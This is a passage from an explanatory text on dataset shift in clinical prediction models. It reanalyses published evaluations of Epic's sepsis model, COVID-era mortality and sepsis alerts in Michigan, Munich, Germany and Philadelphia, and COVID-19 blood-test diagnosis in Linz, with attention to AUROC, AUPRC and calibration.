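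Part of the gap came from how each side defined the outcome. Epic relied on billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores from after that point. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

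The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, and the order can raise the score. An evaluation that counts that score credits the model with a diagnosis the doctor has already made. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues in which the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when only scores from before treatment counted.

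The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 does not measure how much Michigan's patients differed from those in the training data, because the researchers also changed the definition of Y, itself a conditional shift, and excluded some of the scores. To measure the effect of the new hospital alone, they would have had to apply the same definition and exclusions at the training hospitals.

Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning each hospital must do before using the model. It said the threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. The choice of threshold cannot explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would still have missed all of the 67% of septic patients whom the model missed at 6.

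According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. These patients had sepsis and were flagged by the alarm, but had not received antibiotics in time. The Michigan researchers cite the same number as a sign of failure, because it is only 7% of the patients with sepsis. That is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how long staff take to check each one and how much patients would benefit from earlier treatment, neither of which the AUROC measures.

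### Why the same model does better at some hospitals

The Michigan study covered only one health system. Lyons and colleagues (2023) then compared the first version's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022 (University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer (Michigan Medicine, article of the same title). The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

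A change in case mix could produce this pattern. If many patients without sepsis have abnormal vital signs and blood results, their scores overlap more with those of septic patients. The same thing happened among the Tufts patients over 69. But nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of cancer, multiple illnesses and sepsis rates, which tend to go together, and all the data came from the pandemic years.

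Similar differences exist within a single health system. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the second version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a network of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to patients' risks being more similar on wards than in emergency departments, and most similar in intensive care. This fits the formula for the AUROC given earlier.

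The inputs may also be less informative in some departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of one hospital, found that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Only lactate had a consistent association in all nine departments. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, though, so a small department will show fewer significant variables even if the associations are equally strong. Machine learning models in the study also performed more consistently across departments than fixed scoring rules did.

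The first version of Epic's sepsis model has continued to perform poorly on average. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, reviewed 22 studies of several Epic models. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the confidence interval Epic had reported. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that hospitals could adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

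The largest published test of that second version is the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Each system had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. For the comparison, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of the stays with sepsis.

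| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis incidence before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
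| AUROC, one score per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, every score, sepsis later in the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The second version did better than the first at all four systems. The first version's AUROC, counted per stay, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Performance still differed between hospitals after fine-tuning. The second version did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, as one would expect if infections acquired outside hospital are easier to predict than those acquired during a long stay. Both systems with the lower AUROCs were single academic centres with more complicated patients, which resembles the pattern Lyons and colleagues found with the first version.

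Staff routines also affected which patients the study could include. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory. Later sepsis made up a larger share of the remaining Michigan cases, which may have lowered the model's AUROC there. The exclusion also matters for patients, because the model gave no reliable warning in the excluded cases.

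Thresholds did not carry over between systems either. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. Each of the four systems had a locally adjusted model, so the study shows how well adjusted models work, not how well one fixed model transfers between hospitals. Tufts used the version without local adjustment and had an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, within the range of the four adjusted models. These results don't show how much local adjustment helps, because neither study ran both versions on the same patients.

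### When figures from two hospitals can be compared

The AUROCs from Tufts and the four systems are comparable only if the studies used the same outcome, time window and unit of analysis, and sepsis studies differ on all three.

Changing only the definition of the outcome can change the result considerably. Dutta and colleagues scored 198,494 encounters from 2024 at Mass General Brigham with one model, which the health system had trained on about 250,000 of its own encounters from the year before. They checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which the model had been trained on; SEP-1, the basis of American hospital quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition.

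| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing the sepsis definition moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. The model's AUROC is highest with SEP-1, but its AUPRC is highest with Sepsis-3, which also has the most cases and so the highest baseline AUPRC. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times the baseline for SEP-1 and about 8 times for Sepsis-3, so SEP-1 also ranks first relative to baseline.

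The time window can even change which hospital ranks higher, and so which one someone might choose to learn from. In the table of four health systems, Emory scores higher than Oregon for predicting sepsis within four hours (0.86 versus 0.82), but Oregon scores higher for predicting sepsis at any later point in the stay (0.79 versus 0.76).

The unit of analysis made the largest difference. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per stay but 0.62 when calculated hour by hour. Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-stay method favours the model because it ignores any false alarms that septic patients set off more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues conclude that the per-stay AUROC does not correspond to any decision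 a clinician faces.

Even two studies that evaluate every score may not be comparable. For sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84, far above the 0.62 that Tuttle and colleagues found at Tufts. Local training may explain part of the gap, but the calculations probably differed too. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour after admission, so they compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. A single AUROC for all scores also compares one patient's first hours with another's third day. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission and scores were highest in the first two hours, so a single AUROC would be higher even if the model could not tell which new patients would develop sepsis.

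Alert settings also differ. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues (2026) also simulated an eight-hour silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

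Staff at Tufts and Mass General Brigham could not see the scores, but staff at the four systems received live alerts. This difference could also affect the results, because an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, and so help produce the outcome it predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they think the effect was small because sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched to the new model and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one.

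There is also no standard way to exclude scores generated after doctors have begun to suspect sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores generated after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Excluding scores generated after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this exclusion also changed the mix of patients in the analysis.

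### Six hospitals with the same outcome

Cancer surgery allows a cleaner comparison, because whether a tumour has returned within five years depends less on billing codes or doctors' orders. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six academic hospitals in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, France and Austria who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at the others, keeping patients who had surgery alone separate from those who also had chemotherapy.

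The researchers measured calibration with the Integrated Calibration Index, the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk. For models trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, the index was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 (35 percentage points) in Graz. Tests in Rotterdam and Yokohama alone would have suggested that the models transferred well to other hospitals.

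Five-year recurrence-free survival after surgery alone was 22% at Johns Hopkins, about 25% in Rotterdam and 24% in Yokohama, but 62% in Graz. The patients in Graz also had fewer liver tumours, 1.1 on average compared with 2.9 at Johns Hopkins, so there was some covariate shift, but the models seem to have adjusted little for it. Survival differed by 40 percentage points between Johns Hopkins and Graz, and the models' average error was nearly 35 points. If most of the errors were in the same direction, the recorded inputs accounted for only about 5 points of the difference. The rest could be conditional shift, or the models may have learned too little about the inputs from only 157 patients.

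Across all pairs of hospitals, calibration tended to be worse when the data differed more. Bertsimas and colleagues measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Its rank correlation with calibration error was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. They calculated the divergence on inputs and outcomes together, so it cannot distinguish covariate shift from conditional shift. The reported p-values, 0.004 and below 0.001, are too low because each analysis treats 20 pairs as independent, although they come from five hospitals and each hospital appears in eight of them.

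The researchers also tried to make the models more robust by weighting the training patients to resemble those in a published meta-analysis. This improved average calibration for three of the five training hospitals with surgery alone and four of the five with chemotherapy, and hardly affected how well the models ranked patients. One set of weights, which they describe as a correction for concept shift (their term for conditional shift), depends only on a patient's predicted risk, which is calculated from the inputs. Two patients with the same inputs therefore get the same weight whether or not the cancer returned, so the weighting changes the case mix but not P(Y|X).

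The difference between two hospitals' average five-year outcomes is a much simpler measure, and it predicted calibration about as well. Its rank correlation with calibration error was 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 with chemotherapy. A hospital that knew its own recurrence rate could use this to choose between published models. But a model from a hospital with a similar average is not necessarily useful. The model from Graz was well calibrated for surgery-only patients at the Cleveland Clinic, where recurrence was also relatively low, but it gave nearly all of them a risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy was hardly better than treating everyone.

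## Pre-pandemic models when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The alerts came from the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which had performed poorly there even before the pandemic. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, recalled in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses felt the level of alerts was untenable.

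Singh and others then checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), they counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis. They used a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so each day's number of alerts is also the number of patients with an alert. They aligned the hospitals' calendars by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

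The first three columns of figures below come from their counts, with the shares recalculated to one decimal place. The last column shows what the share would have been if alerts had stayed at 953 a day while the number of inpatients fell.

| Week | Inpatients per day | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% | 9.4% |
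| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 14.7% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 14.6% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at the larger hospitals, but the change varied among the smaller ones.

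### Who left and who arrived

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Singh and his co-authors wrote that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. That would be a conditional shift, as in the invented fever example above. But they also blamed changes in patients' demographics, which on their own would be a covariate shift. Wong and colleagues, who also included Singh, thought cancelled elective surgery and sicker inpatients could explain the higher share of patients with alerts.

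The counts allow a rough test of the first half of that explanation. Patients who come in for planned surgery are usually healthier than other inpatients, so the share of patients with an alert rises when they stay away. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share only to 14.4%. The actual share was 20.5%, so at least 410 of the 1,363 daily alerts, or three in ten, need another explanation. They probably came from new patients or from patients who were sicker than before, although closer monitoring could also have pushed some scores over the threshold.

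The weekly figures suggest that hospitals first emptied beds and then admitted sicker patients. Hospitals had 1,237 fewer inpatients a week after the first case than in the week it occurred, but almost the same number of alerts, so the drop in inpatients accounts for the whole rise in the share. Between the second week and the fifth, the number of inpatients fell by only 5%, but alerts rose by 44%.

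This supports Wong and colleagues' explanation, provided that their "higher average acuity" includes the new COVID-19 patients. It doesn't refute the claim about fever, because the frequency of alerts depends only on P(X), not on outcomes. The increase shows that the inputs changed, but not how many of the alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

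Detecting a conditional shift would have required comparing how often sepsis followed among patients with similar inputs before and during the pandemic. The result would also depend on the definition of sepsis. COVID-19 can itself cause organ failure, and a doctor who also suspected a bacterial infection might have ordered cultures and antibiotics. Some COVID-19 patients would then meet the Sepsis-3 criteria. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals built many of their sepsis procedures around bacterial infection, so an alert for one of these patients would count as correct but might not help the nurse who received it.

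The claim about fever is still plausible, because a model trained years earlier had no COVID-19 test among its inputs to separate the two causes of fever, but the alert counts can't show how large the effect was. Michigan had good reason to pause the alerts even without knowing this. Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, and that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care.

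### Few deaths and large swings in Munich

*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) examines 269 models that predict death in hospital after non-cardiac surgery from information available before the operation. Software built and tuned the models automatically, using 102,666 cases from a university hospital in Munich between June 2014 and December 2019. The study then tested the models against recorded outcomes in 4,802 cases from January to March 2020 and 2,251 from April and May, the first pandemic wave.

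Between the two test periods, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the average AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in each period, so a change in prevalence cannot explain the fall in AUPRC. The best models, which combined the predictions of several others, still had an AUROC of 0.91 in the first wave, down from 0.95, but their AUPRC dropped from 0.26 to 0.09.

The AUPRC can fall much further than the AUROC because it depends heavily on the few patients with the highest scores. Only 22 patients died in the first-wave test group. One common way to calculate the AUPRC is to average the precision at the rank of each patient who died. If the patient with the highest score dies, that death adds 1/22, or 0.045, to the AUPRC, while a death ranked two hundredth adds almost nothing. Three or four of these deaths moving from the top of the list to the middle could therefore account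 for the whole fall from 0.22 to 0.07.

Kagerbauer and colleagues report that the declines were highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test compared the 269 models before and during the first wave as if each model were independent evidence. All the models were predicting the same 22 deaths, so building more models would make the p-value smaller without adding information about patients.

An earlier paper from the same hospital, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023), also covered later patients. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on data up to March 2020. Its AUPRC was 0.144 for held-out patients from before the pandemic and 0.074 in the first wave. It rose to 0.150 in the summer of 2020 and 0.177 in the second wave, then fell to 0.118 after that wave. The recovery suggests that the disturbance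 was temporary, but the AUPRC also varied a good deal without any obvious shift, since the last fall came when the patient mix had almost returned to its pre-pandemic state.

Andonov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.086 for the first-wave AUPRC, which looks far too narrow. Its width matches the result of a standard formula with all 2,251 patients as the sample size, but the precision of the AUPRC depends mostly on the number of deaths. With the 22 deaths as the sample size, the same formula gives an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the pre-pandemic value. The fall in AUROC, from 0.951 to 0.914, is also uncertain, because the two confidence intervals overlap. The Munich results are consistent with either a small or a serious decline in performance.

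Kagerbauer and colleagues tried three ways to make the models more robust. They gave older data less weight, trained only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaled the numerical inputs to a common mean and spread. None of these prevented the decline. Their failure is weak evidence about the kind of shift, because the first two methods used no data from after 2019 and the third did not use changes in the patient mix to decide which old records mattered most. Importance weighting favours old records that resemble the new patients, but the first two methods favoured recent records, which were not necessarily more similar. The paper describes the weights as multiplying the input values. If the researchers did that, a 60-year-old who had surgery halfway through the training period would have entered the model as a 30-year-old.

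Andonov and colleagues retrained their model with the first-wave patients included, and the new version did worse than the old one in the following months, with an AUPRC of 0.052 compared with 0.150. They concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, but the comparison is too weak to show that early retraining does harm. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the researchers also tuned the new model from scratch, so that it used 275 inputs instead of 587. The two versions also seem to have been tested on different patients. The new model's reported sensitivity of 46.2% and its confidence interval fit 6 deaths detected out of 13, although 61 patients died in those months.

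P(X) clearly changed in the Munich data. During the first wave, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases, and patients with severe systemic disease rose from 19.9% to 26.2% of those with a recorded grade. Kagerbauer and colleagues consider covariate shift the most likely cause of the decline, and rule out some other kinds of shift because the death rate stayed the same. But a steady death rate does not rule out a conditional shift, because if patients become sicker and still die at the same rate, the risk for a given set of inputs may have fallen.

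They also see a sign of conditional shift, because the models that did best before the pandemic mostly used different inputs from those that did best during it. This evidence is weak too, because luck plays a large part in picking the best of 269 models on the basis of 22 deaths. They had also deliberately kept overlapping inputs, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit (two measures of red blood cells), so two models could use different inputs to capture much the same information.

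A study with inputs and outcomes from both periods can in principle separate the two kinds of shift by comparing the risk of similar patients between the periods, but there are too few deaths to do that here. Even for all first-wave patients together, 22 deaths are compatible with an expected number from about 14 to 33, and splitting the patients into comparable groups would leave only a few deaths in each.

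### Steady rankings and changing alerts

Larger studies elsewhere found stable AUROCs, but not always a stable number of alerts. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital, using data up to 2017 in Nürtingen and from 2017 and 2018 in Bad Oeynhausen. They tested each model on every later year up to 2021.

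The six models' AUROCs varied by at most 0.014 between years, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In Nürtingen, however, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the prevalence of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts would have been correct in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The increase began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to patients' records, which contained more observations each year. Records in Bad Oeynhausen also grew, but sepsis alerts there stayed between 12% and 13%, so longer records cannot be the whole explanation.

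The researchers concluded that the models remained as useful for clinical decisions as before. They based this on net benefit, which counts the correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for each false one. The penalty depends on the alert threshold. At the Nürtingen sepsis threshold of 2.67%, it is about one thirty-sixth of the value of a correct alert. If all the additional alerts were false, they would cancel out about 1.5 correct alerts per 1,000 patients. A statistical test could easily miss a drop of that size, and the extra alerts might be acceptable if checking a patient takes a minute. They would matter more on a ward where nurses already had too many alarms.

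Calibration gives a better clue to the kind of shift. In Nürtingen, predicted and observed risks diverged for sepsis and delirium, mainly at higher predicted risks, but not for kidney injury. In Bad Oeynhausen, calibration changed slightly, and only for sepsis. The sepsis and delirium labels came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, whereas the kidney injury label came from fixed criteria based on laboratory values. The researchers suggest that coding habits may have changed, which would be a conditional shift caused by the definition of Y.

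They also checked whether calibration for kidney injury only looked more stable because kidney injury was more common and supplied more data. Calibration remained stable when they reduced the number of patients or made kidney injury as rare as delirium. This makes the coding explanation more credible but doesn't confirm it. A covariate shift could also have worsened calibration, as in the earlier age example, and they did not compare outcomes for similar patients in different years.

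*Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined a model used in Philadelphia to predict whether a cancer outpatient will die within 180 days. When the predicted risk is 10% or more, the system prompts the doctor to consider talking with the patient about their wishes for future care. The study covered 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. The number of alerts fell during the pandemic. The model classed about 35% of appointments as high-risk before the pandemic, compared with 28% between June and December 2020. The share of dying patients whom the model missed rose from 41% to 57.5%.

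Patients' age, other illnesses, laboratory values and overall mortality were similar in both periods, but their care was different. Before the pandemic, almost all appointments were in person, and 17.7% of appointments were for patients who had gone six months without a blood test. In the later period, 26.4% of appointments were remote, and 24.1% were for patients without a recent blood test. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without a recent test and 14.0% for the others.

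The missing tests explain only part of the fall in average predicted risk, which Parikh and colleagues report dropped from 13.2% to 11.0%. If the share of appointments without a recent test had stayed at 17.7%, and the average in each group had been the same as in the later period, the overall average would have been about 11.8%. The additional missing tests therefore account for roughly 0.8 of the 2.2 percentage points. This is probably an overestimate, since doctors may have skipped tests mainly for healthier patients. Remote appointments had slightly lower scores than in-person ones (10.3% versus 11.2%), which could explain another 0.2 points at most. The rest may reflect fewer tests among patients who still had some, or differences in health that the records did not capture.

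The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that neither calibration nor overall discrimination declined markedly. Discrimination could hold steady despite the large drop in sensitivity because a dying patient whose predicted risk falls from 11% to 9% may keep the same place in the ranking, but the doctor no longer gets a prompt. The calibration result is harder to explain. If mortality stayed about the same while the average prediction fell by a sixth, predicted and actual mortality must have diverged, unless the two figures came from different sets of appointments.

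This looks like clinical presence shift, the change in testing patterns described earlier. Before the pandemic, a patient without recent blood tests was probably someone the doctor considered stable, but in 2020 the patient might have been avoiding the hospital. A direct test would compare death rates among untested patients in the two periods. Parikh and colleagues compared predicted risks for tested and untested patients but not how many of them died, so their analysis identifies a likely mechanism but doesn't show how much of the loss came from covariate shift and how much from conditional shift.

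### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared periods of different lengths. The 24-hospital study counted alerts weekly and captured the sudden rise in March and April 2020, whereas Cabanillas Silva and colleagues averaged over whole years. In Munich, the two months of the first wave accounted for only about one in eight of the year's operations, so a sharp fall in AUROC during those months would barely have shown in the annual figure. The two German hospitals' yearly AUROCs show no visible COVID-19 effect, but this is weak evidence that there was none in the spring. Parikh and colleagues left March to May 2020 out of their main comparison, so their results describe the months after the first shock.

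The models also made their predictions at different times. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues evaluated theirs at the end of the hospital stay, because diagnosis codes do not record when sepsis or delirium began. By then, the record covers days of observation and treatment, so cases are easier to recognise and the model is probably less sensitive to changes in which patients are admitted. The Munich models used only information staff had before surgery, and the Philadelphia model relied on tests from the previous six months, some of which patients had missed.

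Whether a model's performance appears to rise or fall can depend on the measure. Andonov and colleagues describe a study by Duckworth and colleagues (2021) of a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. After the pandemic began, the model's AUROC fell but its AUPRC rose. Admissions had become much more common, which raises the baseline AUPRC. In Munich, the death rate hardly changed, so the baseline AUPRC hardly changed either.

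All these studies combine patients with and without COVID-19, who may have been affected very differently. Two other studies tested older scores only on patients who had the disease. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* included NEWS2, a pre-pandemic score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. NEWS2 predicted deterioration within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.78. The models in the study had AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.78, so none did better than NEWS2, even though several had been developed specifically for COVID-19.

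The other, *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, used data from 3,514 admissions to six Dutch hospitals. Researchers trained a new model on patients admitted before August 2020 and tested it on later ones. Its partial AUROC, which covers only part of the curve, was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the National Early Warning Score. The new model may have done better because the relationship between vital signs and deterioration was different in COVID-19. But it also had 18 inputs and used a more flexible method, so it might have beaten the older score in any group of patients. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to train the same kind of model, with the same inputs, on pre-pandemic patients and test it on the same COVID-19 patients.

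## COVID-19 models across waves and variants

Models trained on COVID-19 patients were based on data about the disease itself, but the pandemic kept changing after their developers had collected that data. New variants, versions of the virus with different mutations, replaced older ones. Alpha spread through Britain in the winter of 2020–21, Delta followed in 2021, and Omicron was dominant by early 2022. Over the same two years, doctors adopted steroids and antiviral drugs, vaccination campaigns began, testing expanded, and influenza nearly disappeared and then returned.

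The effect of each change depends on what the model predicts. A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient is infected, and Y is usually the result of a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. A prognostic model estimates whether an infected patient will deteriorate or die. The table shows which parts of the joint distribution each change can alter. "Inputs within each outcome group" stands for P(X|Y) and "risk at given inputs" for P(Y|X).

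| Task | Change | Inputs, P(X) | Outcome rate, P(Y) | Inputs within each outcome group | Risk at given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | New variant | Yes | If it spreads faster | If the illness looks different | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Immunity | Yes | Yes | If infections are milder | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Treatment | Only if it starts before the blood sample | No | Only if it starts before the sample | Only if it starts before the sample |
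| Diagnosis | Who gets tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if staff act on something the inputs omit |
| Diagnosis | Prevalence alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diagnosis | Other viruses | Yes | If more uninfected people seek tests | Yes, among the uninfected | Yes |
| Prognosis | New variant | If patients arrive sicker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prognosis | Immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the inputs capture it |
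| Prognosis | Treatment in hospital | No, if inputs date from admission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prognosis | Who gets tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the inputs omit a relevant difference |
| Prognosis | Prevalence alone | Only through crowding | Only through crowding | Only through crowding | Only through crowding |
| Prognosis | Other viruses | Only through double infections | Only through double infections | Only through double infections | Only through double infections |

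Several of these changes usually happen together, so knowing when a model's performance fell does not identify the cause. A single change can also affect predictions in two ways. Vaccinated patients may arrive at hospital with better oxygen levels, which a prognostic model takes into account. They may also have a lower risk of death than unvaccinated patients with the same oxygen level, which the model cannot account for unless vaccination is an input.

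### Blood tests in Linz

Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, tried to diagnose COVID-19 from routine blood samples at a university hospital in Linz, Austria. Their models used the 100 most common blood measurements, markers showing which of these were missing, and the patient's age, sex and inpatient or outpatient status. The data included 9,014 cases from 2020 with a PCR result, 1,037 of them positive. The researchers added 70,870 cases from 2019 and counted them all as negative, because the virus had not yet reached Austria.

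The study compared six kinds of model under three test designs. The figures below are for gradient-boosted trees, which the second version of Epic's sepsis model also uses.

| Training data | Test patients | Share infected | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from 2019 and 2020 | Random fifth of all patients | 1.2% | 0.963 | 0.556 |
| All of 2019 outside the test, random selection from 2020 | Random fifth of the 2020 patients | 8.2% | 0.917 | 0.622 |
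| 2019 and 2020 up to October | Everyone from November and December 2020 | 31.6% | 0.814 | 0.708 |

The AUPRC rises even though the AUROC falls, because infection is more common in each successive test group, which raises the AUPRC baseline. The trees' AUPRC was about 45 times the baseline in the first test and 2.2 times in the last.

The first fall in AUROC, from 0.963 to 0.917, does not mean that the model got worse over time, because about 86% of the uninfected patients in the first test came from 2019 and were easier to tell apart from infected patients. If the first two training runs produced similar models, an overall AUROC of 0.963 implies that the model ranked infected patients above uninfected patients from 2019 in about 97% of pairs, compared with 92% for uninfected patients from 2020. Roland and colleagues suggest that many of the 2020 patients had a PCR test because they had symptoms,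 and that patients with similar symptoms tend to have similar blood results whether or not they have COVID-19.

The model may also have learned to recognise the year. Admission type was an input, and inpatients made up 88% of the 2020 cases but 60% of the 2019 cases. Since every infection dated from 2020, anything typical of that year would help in the first test, much as a scanner's mark helps a network that reads chest X-rays. If a hospital screened all its blood samples, it would include easier cases than the patients already suspected of having COVID-19, but none would date from 2019, so recognising the year would not help.

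The second fall, from 0.917 to 0.814, is better evidence of a shift during 2020, and Roland and colleagues interpret it that way. But the model also had fewer infected cases to learn from when it was trained on 80% of the cases up to October (about 230) than when it was trained on a random 60% of the 2020 cases (about 620). It might have done worse with so few examples even if nothing about the patients had changed. The researchers could have tested this by repeating the random split with only 230 infected cases in the training data.

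The random split within 2020 may also have inflated the model's measured performance. About 73% of the infected cases came from November and December, while 76% of the uninfected ones came from earlier months. Predicting infection only from whether a sample dated from before or after 1 November would therefore have given an AUROC of about 0.74. The date was not an input to the trees, but blood values and the choice of tests can vary with the season. Such seasonal differences would help the model much more in a test that mixed the months than in one limited to November and December.

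The best single input, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.67, 0.68 and 0.66 in the three tests. If it was the same input each time, its relationship with infection hardly changed, and the losses came from the more complicated patterns the models had learned. All six kinds of model did worse at each step. The reported p-value of 0.016 is the probability of six independent coin tosses all landing heads. Because the models shared the same patients, their results were not independent, and the p-value overstates the evidence, as the comparison of 269 models in Munich did.

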